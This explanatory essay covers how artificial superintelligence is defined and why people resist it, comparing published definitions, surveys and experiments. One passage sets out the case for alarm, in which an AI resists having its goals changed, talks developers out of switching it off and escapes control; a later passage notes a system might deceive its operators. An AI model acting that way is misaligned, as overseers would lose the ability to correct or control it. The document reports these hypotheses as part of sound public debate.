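# Artificial superintelligence: what the term means and why people resist the idea

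## What is being claimed, and three ways of resisting it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at all, or virtually all, cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which humans the system must outperform and by how much. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a ban, uses a demanding definition, under which the system would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, notes that many leading AI companies say they aim to build such a system in the coming decade.

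One explanation of why many people dislike the idea of superintelligence is psychological. People take pride in being the cleverest beings they know of, so the thought of a technology that is better than they are at every cognitive task hurts. On this explanation, the hurt accounts for much of the reaction to superintelligence, from nervous jokes to calls for a ban. Some writers add it to a series of humiliations that begins with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. *Who Are You, AI?*, by Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr, describes AI as a potential fourth humiliation of humanity.

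The wounded-pride explanation requires both that the idea of superintelligence hurts people and that this hurt drives what they go on to believe and demand. People could be hurt by the idea but resist it for another reason, just as someone who dreads hospitals may turn down an operation because the odds are poor. Researchers could, in principle, test the explanation. If wounded pride is the main cause of resistance, people should resist even a superintelligence that they knew to be safe and that left their income untouched, and those who most value their own intelligence should resist most strongly. If fear of harm is the main cause, a believable guarantee of safety should remove most of the resistance.

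### What the machine would have to do

A cognitive task is one whose success depends on processing information rather than on physical strength or dexterity. Translating a contract is a cognitive task, unlike carrying a piano upstairs. Much work involves both kinds of task. A surgeon, for example, has to decide where to cut and then make the cut with a steady hand.

Narrow AI performs well in only one domain, though sometimes far better than humans. A chess program that beats the world champion cannot draft a letter. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, though some authors set the bar at expert level. Such a system could keep a firm's accounts, learn a new filing scheme from a colleague's explanation and write the minutes of a meeting. A superintelligence would be better than the best humans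 at mathematics, negotiation, planning and writing.

People have lived with narrow superhuman machines for decades, and few feel diminished because a calculator is better than they are at long division. They are still better than the calculator at many other tasks. A superintelligence would outperform them at every cognitive task, so the claim about hurt concerns superintelligence in particular. Evidence about how people feel towards a single clever tool is only indirectly relevant to it.

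### Disbelief, aversion and opposition

"Resistance" to superintelligence can mean disbelief, aversion or opposition. Disbelief is the forecast that superintelligence will not come. Aversion is distress or dislike at the idea. Opposition is the judgement that nobody should build it.

Three invented speakers show that a person can have any one of these kinds of resistance without the others. A software engineer says, "It isn't going to happen. These systems will get better at some things and stall at others. It doesn't worry me, and I see no point in banning something nobody can build." A translator says, "I think it's coming, and I hate it. I spent thirty years getting good at translation. But my sister has a disease that no doctor can treat, and if a machine could find the cure, I'd want it built." An AI researcher says, "I expect it within ten years, and I find the prospect thrilling. But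 nobody should build it until we know how to control it."

Wounded pride explains the translator's resistance well. It may or may not explain the engineer's, since his calm could be a defence or could simply come from having looked at the evidence and made a forecast. It does little to explain the resistance of the researcher, who feels no distress and would stop the work anyway.

The researcher's combination of views is common among campaigners. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Hardin (2026) announced the institute's initiative and included a prediction that AI systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Expecting superintelligence gives people a motive to oppose it, whereas someone sure it is impossible has little reason to want a ban, except perhaps to prevent harm from failed attempts.

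Opposition also comes in degrees. The Future of Life Institute asks for a prohibition that would end once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed its call. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority of Americans thought either that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI or that developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Counting both groups as opponents gives a large total, but the second group would accept the technology if those conditions were met.

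Larger surveys suggest that these attitudes don't always go together among ordinary people either. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked 1,099 US adults about advanced AI in mid-2023 for *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Among those who thought superintelligence would ever arrive, the median respondent expected it in five years. In the whole sample, 62.9% supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems.

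From these totals, we can work out only the minimum number of people who gave a particular combination of answers. If the percentages are all based on the same respondents, at least 15% backed the ban without agreeing that extinction was likely, and at least 20% backed it while agreeing that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. Those people had some reason other than expecting doom. Possible reasons include hurt pride, worry about work, and plain caution, since a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would disagree that it is "likely" but could still find it far too high.

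People can also worry about AI without wanting to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 US adults. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted AI stopped completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI to compete, and many hoped it would lead to medical discoveries. The questions concerned AI in general, so some respondents might well have wanted superintelligence stopped.

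### The reasoned case for alarm

The argument for alarm about superintelligence begins with training, which largely shapes an AI system's goals and may leave it with ones that nobody chose. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent people from giving it a different one, because it would then stop pursuing the first. This hardly matters with a weaker system, since its developers can notice the problem and switch it off. A superintelligence would be better than its developers at planning, persuasion and research, so it could anticipate their attempt to switch it off, talk them out of it, and perhaps find a means of escape they had never considered. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment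 would be irreversible, because nobody could then regain control or change its goals. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer raises the difficulty that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to an intelligence so far beyond their own, even if it were obedient. Critics can dispute each step. A superintelligence might have no goals of the relevant kind, or engineers might learn to keep it correctable while it is still weak enough to study.

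Someone who accepts these premises has a reason to oppose superintelligence, so injured pride is not needed to explain the view. Any particular opponent may still hold it for some other reason, since people can sign a petition for one reason and defend it with another. But the concerns that the Future of Life Institute lists beside its call for a ban are mostly about concrete harm: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and civil liberties, loss of control, national security and extinction. Only one, the loss of dignity, comes close to injured pride.

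### What could count as evidence

Researchers can study these reactions through surveys, personal testimony, history and experiments. The first three can address superintelligence, or something of comparable importance, but they are poor at isolating causes. Experiments are good at this, but most so far have been about other subjects.

Many opinion surveys ask only about AI as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. A respondent could give both answers while thinking only of chatbots and self-driving trucks. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* presents what its pollsters believed was the first large public survey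 specifically about AGI and superintelligence, and encourages independent researchers to run more. Independent repetition matters because the institute campaigns for a ban and so has an interest in the result.

Using the word "superintelligence" in a survey question doesn't establish what respondents understand by it. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the 1,099 adults who forecast in 2023 when superintelligence would arrive received no definition of it. Their median forecasts were two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Many authors use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for the same thing, and most people who distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence expect some time to pass between them, so the respondents were probably guessing what the terms meant as well as when the technologies would arrive.

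Some people who have thought about superintelligence describe how the idea affected them. Their testimony is the most direct evidence that it can hurt people. But those who publish such accounts are seldom typical, and they can report a feeling accurately while being wrong about its cause.

In past cases, chiefly the reception of Copernicus and Darwin, scholars can compare the injury to human pride that later writers described with what people said at the time. But a superintelligence might take people's jobs and act against its critics, which a theory about the planets could not do. Even good evidence that astronomy hurt people's pride would therefore not show how much of today's reaction is hurt pride and how much is fear of harm.

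### The distance between the experiments and superintelligence

In a typical experiment, psychologists describe a situation to one group of people, change a single detail for another group and compare the answers. The details usually come from present-day working life. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) asked participants to imagine being on a consulting team preparing a presentation for a client. Help came from either a colleague or ChatGPT, either on request or unasked, and participants rated how threatened they felt. This design can show whether a chatbot's help feels threatening, but not how people would react to learning that no consultant would ever again be the best at anything.

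The measures can be as local as the scenarios. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines "perceived AI threat" as the belief that AI may harm one's own opportunities, career, social standing or the value of one's abilities, and distinguishes this from a negative attitude to AI in general. A student could score high because of worries about next year's job market without ever having thought about superintelligence.

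*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, that used short descriptions of Corion, a hypothetical "smart artificial assistant". The researchers varied whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel, and predicted that each trait would make AI seem more threatening. They did not vary whether Corion surpassed human beings, which the claim about hurt depends on.

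*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem in older research on eerie, almost-human robots. Today's robots lack some human abilities, so unease about them may be a reasonable response to their shortcomings. To rule out that explanation, the researchers asked people to imagine robots indistinguishable from humans. In the first study, 204 participants saw a photograph of either an existing robot or a human, and some of those who saw a human were told it was an advanced robot. People felt less comfortable about interacting with the supposed robot than with the human, but more comfortable than with the existing robots. This is good evidence that the label alone can put people off. But the imagined robot only equals a human, so the result is not direct evidence about reactions to superintelligence.

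In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) favour experiments on technologies that do not yet exist, but they identify three problems. First, people predict their own future feelings badly, even in situations they know well. Second, the technology may turn out differently from its description. Some twenty years ago, pollsters asked the public about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind, but nanotechnology then developed in another direction. Third, society may change, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people readier to accept care robots. More realistic simulations help only with the first problem. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to choose technologies that have at least reached a small-scale prototype and whose effects would be moderate and quick to appear. They acknowledge that AI's "civilization-changing scenarios" are hard to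 test, and recommend narrower subjects such as self-driving cars or medical triage. Following this advice would produce sounder results, but it would also mean studying technologies other than superintelligence.

Superintelligence is also unusually hard to simulate in an experiment. Psychologists have often simulated a future chatbot or robot by having a person secretly supply its answers, but no person can play a machine that outthinks every human being. Experimenters could stage a fragment, perhaps a quiz in which the supposed machine has seen the answers beforehand, but otherwise they would have to rely on a written description and the participant's imagination. Rahwan and colleagues warn that some participants fill such gaps with science fiction they already know. People do this outside the laboratory too. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times said his main worry about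 AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and then brought up *Terminator*.

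## Defining a system better than humans at all cognitive tasks

Nobody can test a claim about superintelligence without deciding what would count as one. That decision involves four choices: which tasks matter, how many of them the system must do better than people, which people it must outperform, and by how much. Published definitions differ on all four, enough that a system could be a superintelligence under one definition and fall well short under another.

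### Five definitions, 1965 to 2026

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must outperform even the cleverest individual by a large margin, though Good gives no number. The word "all" matters because Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines that are better than itself. If he had written "most", machine design might have been an exception. Good supported building such a machine and began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

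Later authors stopped requiring superiority at "all" tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as real-time conversation. In a 2009 essay for the online magazine Edge, he wrote of "every significant cognitive domain". His best-known definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions the best brains, so a reader can take "humans" to mean typical people or the most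 able ones. "Of interest" is also vague, since people disagree about which domains are interesting.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It defines levels of performance with percentiles instead of adjectives. A system at the top level "outperforms 100% of humans". AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is at that level in one domain, so it counts as superhuman narrow AI. A system at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks would be a superintelligence. The tasks must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, which rules out a fixed collection of narrow programs, however large.

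Morris and colleagues set no minimum margin, so a system that is only slightly better than the world's best humans qualifies. They also do not specify the share of tasks on which it must outperform humans. They expect that share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people count as generally intelligent despite being bad at some things.

Under the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, a superintelligence must significantly outperform "all humans" on "essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" most naturally means each person individually, but it could also mean humanity working together. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had described superintelligence as a system more intelligent than all humans put together. This second standard is much harder to meet, since a machine could outperform every individual chemist and still do far worse than the world's chemists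 working together.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an example, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably beat them, and finish in about a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have about a year to outdo 200,000 person-years of work. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, set the bar this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, since one AI system may run as millions of copies at once.

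They also point out that a system could be superhuman through breadth alone. No human is an expert in surgery, tax law, Sanskrit and every other field. A system that reached expert level across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding it in any, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, though it would not meet their definition.

The wounded-pride explanation depends mostly on whether a system can beat the best individual in every field, because people whose pride is hurt probably compare themselves with the machine one to one. Such a system would already outrank them, and one that could also beat 20,000 experts at once would hurt their pride only a little more. But the second system could do far more in the world, so arguments about safety depend more on that higher standard.

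### How large a lead?

"Far", "much", "greatly" and "significantly" leave the size of the lead to the reader. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a calculation. It groups test tasks into families and compares the system with a team of human experts, or with the best existing automated system, in each family:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $q_A$ is the system's average quality on the family's tasks, $q_H$ is the experts' average, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it. The system wins the family if $m$ reaches a set value, such as 2.

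This makes the test precise, but $m$ measures how confident testers can be that a lead exists, not how large the lead is. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a system leads by one point on average, with a standard deviation of ten points across tasks. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 2 and $m$ is 0.5, so the system fails. With 400 similar tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and $m$ is 2, so it passes with the same one-point lead.

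On some tasks, no machine can outperform the best humans. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so even a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky therefore requires that in each domain a superintelligence either be better than all humans by a significant margin or perform optimally, meaning that nothing could do better.

### One invented system, five definitions

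The table shows how much these choices matter. It gives an invented system's scores out of 100 on ten tasks, beside those of three human rivals. The "best person" is whoever is best in the world at each task, so the column may describe ten different people. The "expert organisation" can always give a task to its most able member, so it never scores below the best person. Genewein and colleagues make the same assumption about their collectives.

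| Task | System | Median person | Best person | Expert organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play noughts and crosses | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast elections | 74 | 50 | 70 | 72 |
| Translate a contract | 97 | 10 | 85 | 90 |
| Prove a new theorem | 90 | 2 | 70 | 80 |
| Diagnose a rare disease | 92 | 5 | 75 | 85 |
| Learn an unfamiliar game | 95 | 40 | 80 | 82 |
| Write a comic novel | 80 | 10 | 68 | 68 |
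| Settle a trade dispute | 70 | 20 | 55 | 80 |
| Design an airliner | 60 | 1 | 15 | 90 |
| Plan a vaccine programme | 65 | 1 | 20 | 92 |

To decide whether a system meets these definitions, we have to put numbers on their vague words. We take "far", "greatly" and "significantly" to mean a lead of at least ten points. We take "virtually all" and "essentially all" to mean at least nine tasks out of ten, and we use the same threshold for the share that Morris and colleagues leave open.

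| Definition | Rival | Lead needed | Tasks needed | Tasks won | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Best person | 10 points | 10 | 8 | No |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, "humans" as typical people | Median person | 10 points | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, "humans" as the most able | Best person | 10 points | 9 | 8 | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Best person | Any | 9 | 9 | Yes |
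| Future of Life Institute | Best person | 10 points | 9 | 8 | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Expert organisation | Any | 9 | 6 | No |

Small changes to the scoring would alter some of these verdicts. The system leads the best person by at least ten points at every task except noughts and crosses, where it draws, and forecasting elections, where it leads by four. If we follow Yudkowsky and give credit for perfect play, its total rises from eight to nine, which makes it a superintelligence under the Future of Life Institute's definition and the stricter reading of Bostrom's. Lowering the required lead to four points would have the same effect, because the election forecasts would then count.

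Good's definition is harder to satisfy. No machine could meet it literally, because none can far surpass a careful player at noughts and crosses. Even if perfect play counted as success, the invented system would fail on its election forecasts. This failure may be unavoidable, because elections depend partly on chance. The best possible forecaster might score only 76, too low for a ten-point lead over the best person. Requiring a large lead makes sense only for tasks where people are still far from the best possible performance.

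The negative verdict under Genewein and colleagues' definition is harder to overturn. The expert organisation wins outright on the trade dispute, the airliner and the vaccine programme, which are all large projects that thousands of people can divide among themselves. It leads by more than 25 points on the airliner and the vaccine programme, so a small change to the rules would not reverse those results.

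### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are cleverer than people. He thinks it therefore makes no sense to place minds on a ladder with mice at the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence at the top.

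Kelly is right that the question of which system is smarter often has no answer. In the table, the invented system is better than the expert organisation at proving theorems but worse at designing airliners. Whether it is "smarter" overall depends on how much each task counts, which the scores don't determine.

But we don't need a common scale to rank one competitor above another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. It is then ahead however the tasks are weighted. Economists and game theorists call this dominance. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AI in roughly this way. The system must outperform a human player in at least one game and never do worse than the human in any other. The definition also requires that human experts not judge the system's play to be below average. The invented system dominates the best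 person in the table, with nine wins and a draw.

The reply works because it compares results on tasks and needs no theory of what intelligence is. Fortune noted that researchers have no widely accepted definition of intelligence, which makes "more intelligent than a human" hard to define. "Better than any human at each of these tasks" avoids most of that problem if people can agree on how to judge the tasks. They can for chess and theorems, but comic novels are harder to judge.

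Kelly also argued that every mind has to make trade-offs, so none can be the best at everything. This is a different kind of objection. It is a prediction that nobody will build a dominant system, so it presupposes that the idea of one makes sense. Whether the prediction is right depends partly on what counts as one system. A single brain or program may have to sacrifice some abilities for others, but a system with many specialised parts could give each task to the part best suited to it. Genewein and colleagues allow a collective of millions of AI instances to count as a single superintelligence.

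Kelly's point about scales has more force against definitions that say "virtually all", because someone has to decide which exceptions are minor. Suppose the testers replace the trade dispute, the airliner and the vaccine programme with three more kinds of translation, at which the system also beats the expert organisation. It now wins nine tasks out of ten and becomes a superintelligence under Genewein and colleagues' definition, although the system itself has not changed. Even counting tasks involves a choice about weights, because translating from French, German and Japanese could count as one task or three.

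Morris and colleagues propose a practical way around this problem: a test that people keep extending with new tasks, while testers look for things that people can typically do and the system cannot. If testers find only rare and peculiar failures, the system is general for practical purposes, and most reasonable ways of weighting the tasks would lead to the same conclusion. If they keep finding important failures, as they would with the airliner, the weights still matter and Kelly's objection still applies.

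### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical answer to the question of weights in 2007. Their score is a weighted average of how well an agent would do in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far. An environment, $\mu$, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a video game returns a picture and a number of points. The set $E$ contains all computable environments, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's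 score.

Each environment is weighted by the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Every environment therefore has some weight, but simple environments have much more than complicated ones.

The score is continuous because it adds up rewards that can vary by any amount. An agent that improves slightly in one environment and gets no worse in the others scores slightly higher. The formula doesn't refer to humans, so human level is not a special point on the scale. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, earns the highest possible score by definition.

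Nobody can compute the score exactly. To find $K(\mu)$, one would have to show that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. AIXI is also uncomputable. Researchers have designed approximations that improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation to keep improving steadily.

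The weights also depend on the reference computer. Switching computers changes each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other. If that number is 100, an environment's weight could change by a factor of up to $2^{100}$. Theorists often treat this as a detail, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may matter in practice.

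The paper, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses their measure as background and doesn't calculate a score for any AI system. If intelligence lies on a continuum, the paper can describe human-level AI and superintelligence as broad regions of it without giving either an exact boundary. The measure also sets an upper limit, since even a very powerful superintelligence would score below AIXI.

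This is a reasonable use of the score, but a high score would not by itself make a system a superintelligence under their own definition, because an average lets strong results make up for weak ones. In the ten-task example, with equal weights, the expert organisation averages 83.9 and the system 82.3, even though the organisation loses six of the ten tasks. Without the airliner, the system leads by 84.8 to 83.2. Similarly, an agent could gain a high Legg-Hutter score by excelling in simple environments that nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the environments to tasks of "current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. People would also have to decide which tasks are of interest, which is the judgement the formula was supposed to replace.

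### Tools and the moving human baseline

People perform better with better tools, so any definition that compares machines with humans sets a standard that changes as tools improve. An accountant with a spreadsheet does work that would have taken a roomful of clerks in 1930. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people may use any tool they can invent. People could then match a superintelligence at every task by building one and asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever count as superintelligent.

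Their answer is to limit the imagined experts to the technology and culture of 2010, including its textbooks and education. The experts would have the internet, search engines and supercomputers, but no modern language models. The authors judge that ten years with those resources would not be enough to build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem.

Fixing the date keeps the standard constant, but it makes direct testing impossible and may make the standard less informative over time. Nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010, so testers would have to estimate what such a group could do, perhaps from what research fields of that size achieved before then. By 2035, ordinary research teams with AI assistants might themselves outperform the experts of 2010. A machine could then qualify as a superintelligence while being only modestly better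 than the people working alongside it.

Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suggest that the answer may vary with the task. They argue that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids reveals little about whether the car is safe enough, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. This approach suits decisions about whether to use a particular system now, but a definition that should mean the same thing in twenty years works better if it specifies tools from a fixed date.

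Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. Suppose an AI system designs successful drugs in 80% of attempts on its own and in 90% when a hundred chemists help it. The system fails the test because the chemists still improve its results. It would pass if their help left the success rate at 80% and the same was true of virtually every other task. The test doesn't need to specify a date, because the humans may use whatever tools they have.

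The authors rejected it for two reasons. First, it is harder to meet than their own definition, perhaps much harder, because people might still add something useful long after AI had surpassed the experts of 2010. Second, the name wrongly suggests that people would have nothing left to do. Even if they could no longer improve the system's cognitive work, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people found worthwhile. In the drug example, the chemists would have nothing to add to the design, but people would still have to choose which diseases to treat.

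The rejected definition may still be closer to what troubles many people. Someone who dreads having nothing left to contribute worries about whether the machine would do any better with his help, and he can learn little about that from how an imaginary organisation in 2010 would perform.

### What the definitions leave open

None of the five definitions requires a superintelligence to be conscious. Bostrom said in 1998 that he was leaving the question open, and Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system can do, regardless of its internal processes.

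The definitions also don't require the system to have motives. A system could plan better than any human without having goals of its own. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from ability, and point out that developers could choose to use a very capable system as a tool under close human control. They also expect the most extreme risks to arise mainly at the highest levels of ability, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The argument for alarm therefore needs a separate premise about the system's goals.

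Most definitions also don't require a body. Morris and colleagues regard physical skills as useful but not necessary for a system to qualify. A superintelligence could work out the best way to get a piano up a narrow staircase and still need people to carry it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* is an exception, since its top level requires near-maximum scores on measures of embodiment. Bostrom also left open what the system would be made of, and mentioned networked computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities.

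A superintelligence could also be ignorant of many things and unable to do many others. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any intelligence. No signal travels faster than light, and no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Measurements have finite precision, so some events would remain unpredictable. These limits seldom show whether a particular feat is possible. Genewein and colleagues say, for example, that the limits give no easy answer about whether ageing could be cured or the pre-industrial climate restored. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a drug's side effects appeared only after five years, and no simulation could predict them accurately, a superintelligence would have to wait five years to discover them.

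## How superintelligence differs from human-level AI

An AI system exactly as good as a typical person at every cognitive task would be human-level but would not meet any definition of superintelligence. Unusually clever people would still be better than it at tasks such as forecasting elections and learning new games. People confuse the two ideas partly because writers define AGI by very different standards. Another reason is that no real system is likely to be equally good at everything, so a machine could reach human level at some tasks long before others.

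### Where authors set the bar for AGI

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and requires the system to match both the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. It doesn't require the combined knowledge of all educated people, so an AGI under this definition need not be both a dermatologist and a patent lawyer.

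Other definitions are based on the jobs a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in expert surveys, for systems that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that such definitions reduce scientific and social questions to economic ones. They also cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A popular enough product could earn that much without being able to do most jobs.

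The most demanding definitions of AGI leave little or no room between it and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes a category for AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In their 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define AGI as AI that can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Such a system would be a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition. Two people could therefore agree that AGI is five years away while one expects a machine as capable as a competent office worker and the other expects one cleverer than anyone alive. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an "illusion of consensus".

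The philosopher David Chalmers avoided the problem in 2010 by using three terms. "AI" meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" meant one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, meant one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. These terms distinguish the levels, but the mouse comparison assumes that intelligence has a single scale, an assumption Kelly rejects.

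### Are humans general intelligences?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) argues that human-level AI differs from AGI because humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so a single task that another agent can learn but people cannot would show that humans are not general.

Yampolskiy takes one example from Yann LeCun, another computer scientist. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the brain's visual system depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. In LeCun's thought experiment, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently shuffles the fibres. The signal would contain as much information as before, and a program that made no assumptions about which fibres were neighbours could learn equally well from either arrangement.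 But LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has done the experiment, but Yampolskiy also lists tasks that narrow programs could already perform in 2020, such as predicting people's age, sex and smoking status from images of their retinas. He concludes that a true AGI could learn everything people can and a great deal that they can't, which would make it a superintelligence.

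His claim about humans is persuasive. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) supports it by arguing that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks. It adds that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because "human" can refer to different comparison groups.

The conclusion that AGI and superintelligence are the same depends on what it means to learn a task. If it means learning to do the task as well as any agent can, the conclusion follows from the definition. If it means learning to do the task passably, a system could learn every task without excelling at any. Most people who write about AGI mean a machine with roughly the breadth of a human. Yampolskiy gives them a good reason to find a better word than "general", but he doesn't show that such a machine would be close to superintelligence.

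The paper opens with an imagined product launch in which a company announces a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't do these things either. No real developer would build such a system, since any computer can do the multiplication instantly. An AI that matches people at their strengths will almost certainly lack many of their weaknesses.

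### The jagged profile

AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning that they are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this profile by taking ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and scoring each out of 10 percentage points. A total of 100% would mean AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because each ability is capped at 10 points, exceptional skill in mathematics cannot make up for an inability to store memories. The cap also means that the total can show how far a system falls short of an educated adult, but not how far it exceeds one.

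Those scores are now out of date, but later systems are also uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Memory for facts, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence were among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, which infants develop before they can talk.

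If AGI means matching the median person at every task, a system qualifies only when its weakest ability reaches the median. Suppose the median person scores 50 on tests of translation, mathematics and planning, while a system scores 99, 90 and 30. If its planning score rises by 10 points a year, the system becomes human-level after two years, when it is already far above the median in translation and mathematics. A year later it is above the median in all three. The system is therefore at human level only briefly, and it never resembles a typical person. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

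After an AI system passes the median person at a task, it can take a long time to pass the best one. The chess program Mac Hack beat a human in a tournament in 1967, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. If planning followed the same course, a system could spend decades ahead of the typical planner but behind the best ones. During that time, it would be far more capable than a human-level system in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but it would not yet be a superintelligence.

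### How digital systems could pull ahead

Once an AI system has learned a job, its developer can copy its program and memories exactly and run as many copies as the available computers allow. A hospital that wants a hundred more surgeons has to train each of them for years. The developer can also pause the copies, restore them from a backup or move them to better machines.

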